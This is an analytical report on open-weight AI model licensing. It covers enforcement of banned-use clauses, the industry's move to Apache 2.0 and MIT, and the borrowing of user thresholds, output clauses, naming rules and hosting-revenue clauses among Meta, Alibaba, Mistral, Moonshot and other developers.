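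Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which requires users to have accepted the terms. People who fill in Meta's form on Hugging Face have accepted them, but someone who gets the weights from a torrent may never have seen the terms. American courts have generally been skeptical of terms that a website only links to.

The BLOOM license requires anyone who passes the model on to include an enforceable ban in the new agreement, but it does not settle who has to enforce that ban. In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, Kyle Mitchell (2023) imagined that BigScience releases a model, a second company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass him. He found it unclear whether he or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to act. He compared this with a lawsuit over the GPL, a copyleft license, in which the Software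 Freedom Conservancy claimed the right to enforce the license because it had bought televisions containing GPL-licensed software.

Developers would also have to learn of a violation, and Meta confirms that it cannot see what people do with a downloaded Llama model. BigScience, DeepSeek and Google all reserve the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but they cannot remotely restrict a downloaded copy. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues found tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". They suggest that such tools could use hidden markers in a model or its outputs.

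No developer is publicly known to have sued over a banned use of an open-weight model, and McDuff and colleagues noted in 2025 that the clauses remained untested in court. The Chinese military work on Llama, which was revealed by Reuters and not Meta, suggests that the bans do little against a determined user abroad.

A rule can still work without lawsuits. Klyman expects companies to comply because breaking a license is a legal risk, and notes that most users don't want to do the prohibited things anyway. Meta's ban on operating critical infrastructure is a plausible example. According to Meta's FAQ, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid. A utility has lawyers and regulators, and would probably choose another model even if it thought Meta would never find out. The military exception also supports Klyman's view, since large defense contractors would have had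 less need for Meta's permission if they had considered the ban meaningless. The bans therefore restrain companies with something to lose, but the people most likely to cause deliberate harm can ignore them.

A list also protects the developer that publishes it. Klyman describes use policies as a way of shifting responsibility, and possibly liability, from developers to users. Meta's Llama licenses go further and require users to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of the models. A long list takes little effort for a developer that cannot enforce it. In Klyman's sample, developers of open-weight models banned 24.5 kinds of use on average, compared with 20 for developers of closed ones, though the sample excluded the many open-weight developers that had no policy. A company gets this protection whether or not its competitors publish a list, so self-interest alone could explain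 why it has one.

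## The move to standard permissive licenses

DeepSeek and Google dropped their lists of banned uses by replacing the whole license. Between January 2025 and August 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and Meta each released important open-weight models under Apache 2.0 or MIT, as Mistral had first done in 2023. Meta was the last of the five, so it looks more like a follower than a leader on this practice.

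### What Apache 2.0 and MIT grant

The MIT License lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the licensed software "without restriction", as long as every copy includes the copyright notice and the license text. Apache 2.0 requires little more. Anyone who distributes the work must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The permission is irrevocable, so a developer that regrets granting it can only change the terms for later models.

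The main practical difference between Apache 2.0 and MIT is how they treat patents. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes to a work also licenses any of their patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. Google, for example, holds a patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. If it releases a model under Apache 2.0, it can't later sue the model's users over a patent they can't avoid using. Users lose this patent license if they sue anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent. MIT doesn't mention patents. Many lawyers think that its permission to use and sell implies a patent license, but the text doesn't state one.

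Neither license is compatible with a binding list of banned uses, because both let people use the model for any purpose and a separate policy would have to withdraw some of that permission. A developer can write bans into the license itself, as BigScience did with the Apache text, but that makes it a different license. The developer can also ask people to accept a contract before they download the model, but anyone who got it elsewhere would be bound only by the standard license, because both licenses grant rights directly to whoever receives a copy.

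Apache 2.0 allows people who modify a model to put extra terms on their own version. A company could fine-tune an Apache-licensed model and forbid its customers to use the result for gambling, but anyone who objected could use the original model instead.

Doubts about whether copyright covers model weights also matter less under a permissive license. If it doesn't cover them, the developer has only given away rights it never had.

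### Six releases and the reasons for them

| Model | Date | License | Earlier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | None (Mistral's first model) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | DeepSeek's custom license, with banned uses |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 for most Qwen2.5 models, custom licenses for two sizes |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | A modified MIT license for GPT-2 in 2019 |
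| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Google's Gemma terms, with banned uses |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Llama Community License |

Mistral had no earlier license to replace. The European Open Source AI Index (2025), which records what developers publish with their models, links to the Mistral 7B page for the Apache license. In its launch statement, Mistral presented open models as an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly and a protection against censorship and bias. These are reasons to release weights, but they don't explain why Mistral chose a standard license over a custom one.

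DeepSeek explained its choice more directly. It had released V3, the basis for R1, under its custom license in December 2024. In its R1 release note, DeepSeek said it was changing to the MIT license to give clear open access, and that users could train other models on R1's outputs, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek released six distilled models alongside R1, four built on Qwen and two on Llama. The two Llama versions remained subject to Meta's license.

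Alibaba moved to Apache 2.0 gradually. In 2024 it used that license for most sizes of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 but kept its own license for the largest, which had 72 billion parameters. It put all the open-weight Qwen3 models it announced in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, including one with 235 billion parameters. In the announcement, Alibaba said it hoped researchers and developers would build on the models, but it gave no reason for dropping the custom terms.

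The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI advertised their Apache license as free of copyleft restrictions and patent risk, and the patent protection is also a reason to prefer Apache to MIT. The separate usage policy is only a few lines long and requires users to obey the law, which they have to do anyway. OpenAI has a detailed list of banned uses for its paid services, so it could easily have attached a longer policy to gpt-oss.

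Google gave the fullest explanation for changing its license. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) promises developers "autonomy, control, and clarity", and describes Apache 2.0 as an industry standard with well-understood terms. It says developers can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", and "prescriptive" is a fair description of Google's earlier Gemma terms. Google's *Gemma 4* launch announcement says the company had listened to what developers need. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) called the license a significant shift. Google traced the decision to two decades of open-source work on projects such as Android and Kubernetes, and did not mention any other AI developer.

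Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists the license as Apache 2.0 but gives no specific reason for the choice. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay published on the day of the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that spreading powerful AI widely stops any company or government from gaining too much power, and repeats Meta's 2023 argument that openness improves security. Both arguments would apply equally well to a model under the Llama license. However, Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes Amanda Brock, the chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, calling the new models "markedly different from Llama" because the license has no commercial restrictions.

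### Mistral's exceptions

Mistral has been less consistent than its first releases suggested. In May 2024 it released Codestral, a coding model, under a new Non-Production License, which it said balanced openness with business growth. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026), nobody, regardless of company size, may supply a model covered by this license as part of a commercial activity without a separate agreement. Two months later, Mistral used a similar Research License for Mistral Large 2.

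Part of Mistral's Research License probably comes from Meta. It requires anyone who shares Mistral's models to retain an attribution notice in "a 'Notice' text file distributed as part of such copies". The Llama 2 license has the same sentence, except for the names and a few small words. Apache 2.0 also provides for notice files, but its sentence is structured differently. This is better evidence of copying than the similarities between most lists of banned uses. But the sentence covers a minor administrative duty, and the match suggests only that Mistral's lawyers consulted Meta's license when they wanted a restrictive one.

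In December 2025 Mistral returned to Apache 2.0, using it for every model in the Mistral 3 family, including the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, 2025). The company said it aimed to empower developers and put AI "in people's hands".

The return was short-lived, as later that month Mistral released Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters, under what it called a modified MIT license. The modification bars any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using the model, even internally, unless it gets a commercial license from Mistral. VentureBeat pointed out that this label made a critical limitation sound innocuous. Mistral also used the label for Mistral Medium 3.5, according to a July 2026 record by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms.

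When Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, the documentation listed both its weights and its license as "Coming soon" and the previous model's license as Apache 2.0. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that the announcement nevertheless used the word "open-weight" six times.

Mistral published the weights on October 29 under another adapted MIT license, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that most companies may use and modify the model and sell products built on it. A company that runs a "model as a service" business needs a separate license for any commercial use. This means a business that gives customers access to a model through an API or hosted endpoint, with substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. A software company can therefore sell a program that uses Large 4 for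 one fixed function, but a cloud provider can't sell access to the model without Mistral's agreement. The license is less clear about products in which customers write their own prompts, because it refers to "meaningful control over the inputs" but doesn't define "meaningful".

These terms protect Mistral's hosting business and do little to prevent misuse. Mistral warned that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier and promised better safeguards, but KIberblick reports no extra conditions for ordinary products. Mistral still promotes the model as one that organizations can "own, customize, and control".

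### Why developers switched

Developers' dislike of custom terms helps explain which licenses companies chose when they switched, but not why so many switched in 2025 and 2026. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed a "clean Apache 2.0 license" after "the janky Llama licenses of old". Google's complaint about prescriptive terms suggests that it had heard similar objections. But Falcon users had already complained about custom terms in 2023, and Meta kept its license through several generations of Llama.

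The cost of legal review is another plausible reason for the move. A company's lawyers have probably read Apache 2.0 before, but a custom license means new work, and some developers' licenses require that work for every model. IntuitionLabs advises checking each version separately because models in the same family can have different terms. It adds that a standard contract with a cloud provider doesn't override the conditions in a model's license. Google's emphasis on clarity fits this explanation, though Google doesn't estimate its users' review costs. These costs, like the dislike of custom terms, existed well before 2025.

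Competition from Chinese models fits the timing better, at least for Meta. Saini describes Muse Glimmer as an attempt to win developers back from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg criticized American restrictions for helping "foreign labs". Meta also faced American competition. Its model card compares Muse Glimmer with models of similar size from Google and Alibaba. Since Google's Gemma 4 was already under Apache 2.0, a Llama-style license would have given developers a reason to choose Gemma instead. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* instead attributes Meta's return to open weights to a surge in the cost of running AI and companies' desire for more control over their models. That could explain the demand for downloadable models but does little to explain the license.

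Chinese competition can't explain Mistral 7B's permissive license, because the model came out before Chinese models had much influence abroad. R1 can't have started Alibaba's move to permissive licenses either, since Alibaba was already using Apache 2.0 for most of its models in 2024.

Permitting distillation was a documented motive for DeepSeek but a doubtful one for the others. Zuckerberg defended distillation on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he wanted to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". But he was objecting to the Trump administration's plans to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, not explaining Meta's license. Meta had its own interest in distillation because it had distilled Muse Glimmer from its larger model, Muse Spark, but it needed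 nobody's permission for that. Google's switch to Apache 2.0, which has no rule about outputs, also allowed people to train other models on Gemma's outputs, but Google didn't list this among its reasons.

How much a company gives up by using a permissive license seems to explain its choice better than any of these motives. Google, OpenAI and Meta earn their money from other products and keep their strongest models closed or on stricter terms. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion, and Verdict reports that Meta promotes it for agents that run on a user's own computer. A cloud company that hosts a model of this size takes little business from the model's developer. Meta wrote custom terms for the larger Muse Spark, much as Mistral did for Large 4.

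This explanation has exceptions. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their largest open-weight models of early 2025 under permissive licenses, and Mistral did the same with Large 3. Alibaba has a cloud business that can profit when people use Qwen, but DeepSeek and Mistral sell access to their models and risked losing revenue. Mistral dropped the permissive license for its next large model, while DeepSeek has continued to use the MIT license for later releases, including V3.1 and V3.2.

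### Licenses in name only

Many people who choose a permissive license don't follow its few rules. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) audited models, datasets and applications, including 4,077 Hugging Face models labeled with the permissive licenses MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. The researchers searched the files where license text usually appears and counted the text as present if a scanner found at least 90% of it. Only 171 models passed. The other 95.8% lacked the license text, which all three licenses require people to pass on.

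Copyright notices were almost as rare. Only 4.8% of the models had a notice naming the owner, and 3.2% had both the notice and the license text. Of the 16,408 GitHub applications in the same audit, 74.2% had both. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the designs of GitHub and Hugging Face explain much of the gap. GitHub users expect to find a license file in a project's main folder, whereas Hugging Face displays a license label that the uploader enters in the model's description.

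Large organizations did no better at including the license text and a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organizations on Hugging Face, and only seven had both. None of the 116 from Google or the 133 from Meta included the license text.

The 95.8% figure covers only a subset of open-weight models and probably doesn't represent the best-known ones. Jewitt and colleagues traced licenses from data to models to applications, so they needed models with declared training datasets, either their own or those of a model they derived from. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare any datasets. Each model in the sample also had to appear in the code of a GitHub project with at least one star. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are missing from the fifteen organizations, most likely because they rarely disclose training data. The repositories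 for R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss do contain license files. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a later study of license labels, was also limited to models with declared data and could not determine whether such models follow licenses better or worse than others.

Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, argue that reuse without the required text may fall outside the license, leaving users with no permission. The risk of a lawsuit seems small in most cases, because a developer that labeled its model as MIT-licensed would struggle to object when somebody relied on that label, and may have no copyright in the weights to enforce.

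Developers choose a familiar license label because users recognize it, and few people seem to check whether the license itself is there. Even when a model came with complete license documentation, applications kept its copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Keeping the notice takes almost no effort. Complying with a custom license that requires people to pass on a long list of banned uses takes considerably more, so there is little reason to expect better compliance with such licenses.

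Mistral's "modified MIT" licenses rely on the same habit. The label suggests the freedom that users associate with MIT, but the added clause removes it for some of them. If developers attached no value to the name, Mistral would have had little reason to keep it.

### Whether Mistral or DeepSeek led the change

Neither company was the first to use a permissive license for model weights. Google had released its language model BERT under Apache 2.0 in 2018, and TII had put Falcon 40B under the same license four months before Mistral 7B. Meta's researchers had also used such licenses. Jewitt and colleagues' audit included 133 Meta models and datasets with permissive labels. With Muse Glimmer, Meta extended the practice to its main open-weight language models.

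Among the companies that compete for developers today, Mistral has the earlier claim to starting the move to standard permissive licenses. Soon after Llama 2, it showed that a startup could release a strong language model without custom terms. The other companies did not follow at once. A month after Mistral 7B, DeepSeek published a license that banned certain uses, and four months later Google wrote its own terms for Gemma. By the time these companies switched to standard permissive licenses, Mistral had begun to use restrictive licenses for larger models.

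DeepSeek has a stronger claim on timing and persistence. R1 was among the strongest models of any kind when it came out, and all the later releases in the table used permissive licenses. Within two weeks of R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but he was talking about whether to release models, not which license to use. OpenAI, Google and Meta also chose Apache 2.0 rather than DeepSeek's MIT license, and none of them credited DeepSeek with the idea. They probably took the license from ordinary software practice, while R1 increased the pressure to release models that developers would want to use.

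On this evidence, DeepSeek did more than Mistral to make permissive terms normal for leading open-weight models, and both did more than Meta. Their influence is still inferred from dates, and permissive licensing is closer to a convention than a social norm. Willison and VentureBeat criticized custom terms for falling short of open-source software standards, but such criticism has had little effect on Mistral, which released two more models under modified licenses after Devstral 2.

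## Limits on large companies, reuse of outputs and naming

Mistral's revenue limit for Devstral 2 had a precedent in the Llama 2 license, which also set separate terms for the largest companies, although Meta measured size by users rather than revenue. The Llama 2 license also restricted how people could use the model's output, and from 2024 Meta required people using its models to credit Llama by name. These conditions mostly protect the developer's business and do little to prevent misuse. They are also the part of Meta's package that a rival most clearly copied.

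### Llama 2's user threshold and output clause

A user threshold is a clause that places extra duties on companies above a set number of monthly active users. Meta set Llama 2's threshold at 700 million and counted users across all the products of a company and its affiliates, so a large company couldn't avoid the limit by giving the model to a small subsidiary. Companies above the threshold had no rights under the license, even for research, until Meta granted them, and Meta could refuse for any reason.

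Meta counted users only in the calendar month before the release, which for Llama 2 was June 2023. A company with 600 million users that month could keep using Llama 2 even if it reached 800 million a year later. The threshold therefore excluded companies that were already huge, but not startups that grew past it later. Fortune (2023) interpreted it as a move to lock out rivals, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and found the clause at odds with the altruistic tone of Meta's announcement. The one exception was for companies that received Llama 2 from another licensee as part of a finished product for end users, so even a giant could presumably buy office software with Llama 2 built in.

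An output clause limits the use of a model's outputs to improve other models. Llama 2's clause barred users from using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family. A laboratory could fine-tune Llama 2 on answers that Llama 2 had written, but it could not train Mistral 7B on them. It also could not use Llama 2 to select training texts for Mistral 7B, because the clause covered the model as well as its outputs. The ban applied to universities as well as Meta's competitors. It did not cover improving other kinds of AI, such as image generators.

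Other developers had rules about outputs before Meta did. The terms of OpenAI's closed service already barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. BigScience and TII both treated models trained on their own models' outputs as derivatives, but allowed them if they carried the original conditions. Meta brought OpenAI's stricter rule into a license for downloadable weights. The user threshold was new among open-weight licenses, as the earlier ones for BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and the first Falcon models had no terms based on the number of users.

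### Alibaba's license of August 2023

Alibaba released its first open-weight Qwen models, Qwen-7B and a chat version, under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023). Tongyi Qianwen is the Chinese name for Qwen. The license is dated August 3, 2023, sixteen days after the release of Llama 2. TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023) reported that the models were free for researchers and for companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users. The license also has a clause on the reuse of outputs.

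The two licenses share much more than these ideas.

| Subject | Meta, Llama 2 | Alibaba Cloud, Tongyi Qianwen |
|---|---|---|
| What the model includes | "inference-enabling code, training-enabling code, fine-tuning enabling code" | Identical |
| Rights granted | "intellectual property or other rights owned by Meta embodied in the Llama Materials" | "intellectual property or other rights owned by Us embodied in the Materials" |
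| Use of outputs | "to improve any other large language model (excluding Llama 2 or derivative works thereof)" | "to improve any other large language model (excluding Tongyi Qianwen or derivative works thereof)" |
| Attribution | "within a "Notice" text file distributed as a part of such copies" | Identical |
| Lawsuits by users | "intellectual property or other rights owned or licensable by you" | "any intellectual property or other right owned or licensable by you" |
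| Large companies | "greater than 700 million monthly active users in the preceding calendar month" | "your product or service has more than 100 million monthly active users" |

Some of the overlap between Meta's and Alibaba's licenses is stock phrasing, and both borrow from Apache 2.0, from which Alibaba took its rules on marking changed files. But the output clauses are nearly identical except for the product name, and standard open-source licenses don't cover outputs. Both definitions of the model also have the same inconsistency, with a hyphen before "enabling" in "inference-enabling" and "training-enabling" but not in "fine-tuning enabling".

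Alibaba's license contains at least one leftover from Meta's. It defines the licensed materials as Tongyi Qianwen and "Documentation", capitalized like a defined term, but only Meta's license defines that word, in its second definition. The release date at the top of Alibaba's license may be another leftover. Meta's license uses that date to determine which month's users count toward the threshold, but nothing in Alibaba's terms depends on it. The date could be there simply because contracts often have one, but independent drafting can hardly explain the undefined term. Alibaba's lawyers worked from Meta's license, and they did so within about two weeks.

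Alibaba did not copy all of Meta's terms. It placed the agreement under Chinese law and gave the courts in Hangzhou jurisdiction. It also changed how users count toward the threshold. Meta counted users across a whole corporate group in one past month, while Alibaba counts users of the product that contains the model and appears to apply the limit whenever the product passes it. A company with ten apps of 80 million separate users each would be over Meta's threshold and under Alibaba's. A startup whose only app grew from 50 million to 150 million users would have needed permission from Alibaba but not from Meta. Alibaba's limit covers only commercial use, so it is milder than Meta's for researchers at large companies.

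Alibaba's most telling omission is the Acceptable Use Policy. Meta's license incorporates the policy in the sentence just before the output clause, so whoever copied that clause must have seen it. Alibaba kept the terms that protected Meta's business but left out those that Meta presented as protecting the public, and told users only to obey the law and export controls. This suggests that Meta's example had not created an expectation that a responsible release needs a list of banned uses, because a company working directly from Meta's text should have been among the first to feel it.

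Alibaba kept the borrowed threshold for about two years. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* of 2024, which covered a few of its larger models, repeated it in the same words, and Alibaba dropped it when it released the Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0 in April 2025. There is no sign that anyone complained. Meta clearly influenced Alibaba, but Alibaba borrowed the text because it was convenient and gave it up once it wanted more developers to use its models.

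### From an output ban to naming rules

Meta itself dropped the output ban in 2024. Llama 3, released on April 18, still had the ban and added two naming rules. Anyone who distributed the model or a product that used it had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and the name of any model developed from it had to begin with "Llama 3". Llama 3.1, released on July 23, kept the naming rules but removed the ban. Kyle Mitchell's line-by-line comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, lists the missing ban among the main changes.

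The naming rules partly replaced the earlier ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models. The Llama 3.1 license lets developers train any model on Llama's outputs, but if they release that model, its name must begin with "Llama". The clause covers any outputs used to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model and sets no minimum share. A startup that releases a model trained from scratch would therefore have to follow the naming rule even if only one percent of the training text came from Llama 3.1. A hobbyist might not mind, but the rule deters a competitor with its own brand from releasing such a model almost as effectively as a ban.

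Meta relaxed the label rule slightly at the same time. The Llama 3 rule applied to products that "use" the model, and the Llama 3.1 rule applies to products that "contain" it. Meta also shortened the label to "Built with Llama". Mitchell guessed that Meta wanted the brand to suggest a community more than a single vendor. In 2023, Meta had given Llama 2's users no right to its trademarks beyond what they needed to describe the model. A year later, it was licensing the word "Llama" to users so that they could comply with the label rule.

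Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) keeps the naming rules and the threshold of 700 million users. Because Meta counts users again for each version, a company that passed 700 million in May 2024 could use Llama 2 and Llama 3 without permission but needed it for Llama 3.1. The threshold therefore restricted growing companies more than Llama 2's license alone would suggest, at least if they wanted current models.

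The naming rules spread further than the threshold. The chipmaker NVIDIA has one for its Cosmos models, which simulate the physical world. The April 2025 version of its Open Model License requires a credit "on a related website, user interface, blogpost, about page, or product documentation" (NVIDIA, 2025). Meta's license lists the same places in the same order, also with "blogpost" as one word, and both clauses contain the phrase "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model". NVIDIA must have used Meta's text or a copy of it. Alibaba's 2024 license replaced the output ban with a duty to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" on models trained with Qwen's outputs, two months after Meta made a similar change with Llama 3.1.

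TII had already required a credit line for Falcon in May 2023, so Meta did not invent it. NVIDIA can't have taken its clause from TII, whose wording, "built using Falcon LLM technology", is too different.

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that almost no one complies with the label rules of Meta and Moonshot. DeepSeek, a prominent example, complied only partly. The names of the two R1 models that it built on Llama start with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama", which credits Meta's model but doesn't put "Llama" first, as the rules require. Meta is not known to have taken any action. Developers keep writing naming rules because a credit line is free advertising when somebody displays it, and they have this motive whatever other developers do.

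### From user counts to hosting revenue

Moonshot combined a naming rule with a size threshold. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT text with one added sentence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces. The sentence requires a company to display "Kimi K2" on the interface of any commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Large companies that do so don't need to ask Moonshot for permission. Meta's licenses also contained a naming rule and a threshold, but Moonshot used none of Meta's distinctive wording. The 100 million user figure matches the one Alibaba used in 2023, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because 100 million is an obvious round number.

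Moonshot went considerably further with Kimi K3. It introduced the model on its own service in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on July 27. The license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* adds a hosting-revenue clause, which requires companies above a set revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model as a service. The clause has two tests:

1. The company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business. Moonshot defines this as giving others access to a language model, for instance through an API, in a way that lets them "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data".
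2. The combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

A company that meets both tests needs an agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 for any commercial purpose. The revenue doesn't have to come from Kimi K3 or even from AI. Companies that build the model into a specific feature of a product, or only pass requests on to another host, don't count as running such a business. No company needs an agreement for purely internal use, or for use through Moonshot's own service or a host it has certified. Moonshot also kept the K2 rule on displaying the name, with the same two limits.

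Willison (2026) noticed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer called the license a modified MIT license. On the day he wrote, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. A company that sells access to a model has to advertise it, which makes a hosting-revenue clause much easier to enforce than a list of banned uses or an output clause.

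Sources disagree about how many companies the clause affects. The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million limit "comically low" and argued that almost every cloud platform selling access to models was already above it. That seems right for the United States but not for China. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese article on developers' efforts to charge for open models, the country's largest independent seller of model access, SiliconFlow, had total revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. In China the clause therefore mainly affected large groups such as Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance.

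Other Chinese developers set comparable limits in 2026. In April, MiniMax banned commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. For M3, released in June, it requires separate authorization only when a product using the model earns more than $20 million a year, Huxiu reports. Smaller commercial users have to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company once. TMTPost's *免费的代价* points out that this makes M3 stricter than Kimi K3 for small companies. Z.AI set a far higher limit for GLM-5.3. In *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, the engineer Aleinikov (2026) describes that license as practically MIT for anyone with less than $10 billion in revenue.

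Alibaba returned to custom terms for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, and kept a smaller one under Apache 2.0. A company needs a separate agreement for Qwen3.8-Max if its group has more than $50 million in revenue and it runs either a hosting business or what Alibaba calls an "AI Work Assistant". Huxiu explains that this category covers coding and office tools, such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork, but not specialized products like translation and shopping apps. Alibaba thus protects its applications as well as its cloud business. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model released on August 26, every company in either line of business needs permission, whatever its revenue.

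| Model | License date | What the developer counts | Limit | Duty above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Users of all the group's products in June 2023 | 700 million | Get permission for any use |
| Qwen-7B | August 2023 | Monthly users of the commercial product | 100 million | Get permission |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Monthly users or monthly revenue of the product | 100 million or $20 million | Display the model's name |
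| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | Annual revenue of the product | $20 million | Get permission |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Group revenue over 12 months, if the group hosts models | $20 million | Sign an agreement before commercial use |
| Qwen3.8-Max | By August 2026 | Group revenue, if the company hosts models or sells AI work assistants | $50 million | Sign an agreement |

Almost every license that uses a $20 million limit applies it differently. Kimi K2's limit is $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, which is twelve times the limit for Kimi K3. Mistral's limit for Devstral 2 was also monthly, but it applied to the whole company's revenue. MiniMax counts revenue from one product, while Moonshot counts revenue from the whole group. A company with $5 billion in revenue that has just launched a small chatbot could use MiniMax's M3 without an agreement. It could also use Kimi K3 without one,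 unless another part of the group sold access to models.

The idea of charging companies that host a free product is older than any of these licenses. Huxiu compares them with those of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, software companies that have tightened their terms since 2018 because cloud providers were selling hosted versions of their free programs. In 2023, TII had already placed a similar restriction on hosting its open-weight model Falcon 180B. Meta's Llama licenses had no hosting clause, so Moonshot and MiniMax cannot have taken the idea from them.

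Moonshot has become a source for others, though. The license for Mistral Large 4, published three months after Kimi K3's, defines a "model as a service" business partly by Moonshot's unusual phrase, "meaningful control over the inputs", followed by nearly the same list of settings and training data. Mistral had earlier borrowed a sentence on attribution notices from Meta, but it probably drew on Moonshot for this clause, the one that mattered commercially in 2026.

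### Why developers want the clause, and what it costs them

Selling access to open-weight models has become a large business, and the companies that own the servers collect the revenue. Moonshot needs those companies because it is short of computing power. According to Interconnected, the shortage led it to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. A hosting-revenue clause lets a developer with too few servers reach customers through other companies and still ask for a share of the revenue. Moonshot was reportedly seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026, though Huxiu describes the talks as at an early stage. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed an agreement with Moonshot but did not disclose the terms.

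TMTPost stresses that passing $20 million only obliges a company to negotiate and does not trigger a fixed fee. Negotiations are hard with the largest cloud providers because they sell many products under one contract and must decide how much of a customer's bill counts as Kimi revenue. Moonshot needs usage data to check the figure, but the providers have to keep their customers' data private. Huxiu concludes that the new licenses have so far let developers negotiate but have not produced significant revenue that appears in published accounts.

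The clause also carries a legal risk. An American company that downloads free weights may only be receiving information, which the government might struggle to prohibit. Interconnected attributes this argument to Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official. A signed contract with Moonshot is a transaction between an American and a Chinese business, which the Commerce Department can block on national security grounds. Sanctions would also apply more clearly. Meta and Mistral can copy the clause without taking on this risk.

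Some developers release models without the clause. DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Pro under the standard MIT license on August 13, 2026, and raised the peak price of its own service by 350% the same day. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that other hosts could not match the company's costs. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, kept its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT. TMTPost attributes this to Z.AI's reliance on its own platform and API, which brought in 86.5% of its income in the first half of 2026. On this account, developers release free weights to advertise their paid services. The explanation is incomplete, since Moonshot also earned over 70% of its revenue from API access and still added a hosting-revenue clause. Differences in computing capacity may explain more of the variation in licenses.

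Users' reactions don't support the idea of a norm in favor of such terms. When MiniMax replaced the strict M2.7 license with the looser one for M3, some users thanked it for listening to their criticism, while others complained that the new license's definition of commercial use was still vague. People had also objected to Falcon's restrictions in 2023, and nobody seems to have criticized DeepSeek for leaving such terms out.

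### The license for Muse Spark Open

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, on October 15, 2026. It had licensed the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 two months earlier, but it wrote the Muse Model License for the larger model. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, summarizes the license's main conditions. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue has passed $20 million over a 12-month period. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open". The license prohibits military uses and uses in critical infrastructure. Developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing.

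Lambert gives the revenue limit as $20 million a month across the entire business. Riley's 12-month figure is more likely to be correct, because Aleinikov also describes the limit as similar to Kimi K3's. A monthly limit would exempt hosting companies with annual revenue of up to $240 million.

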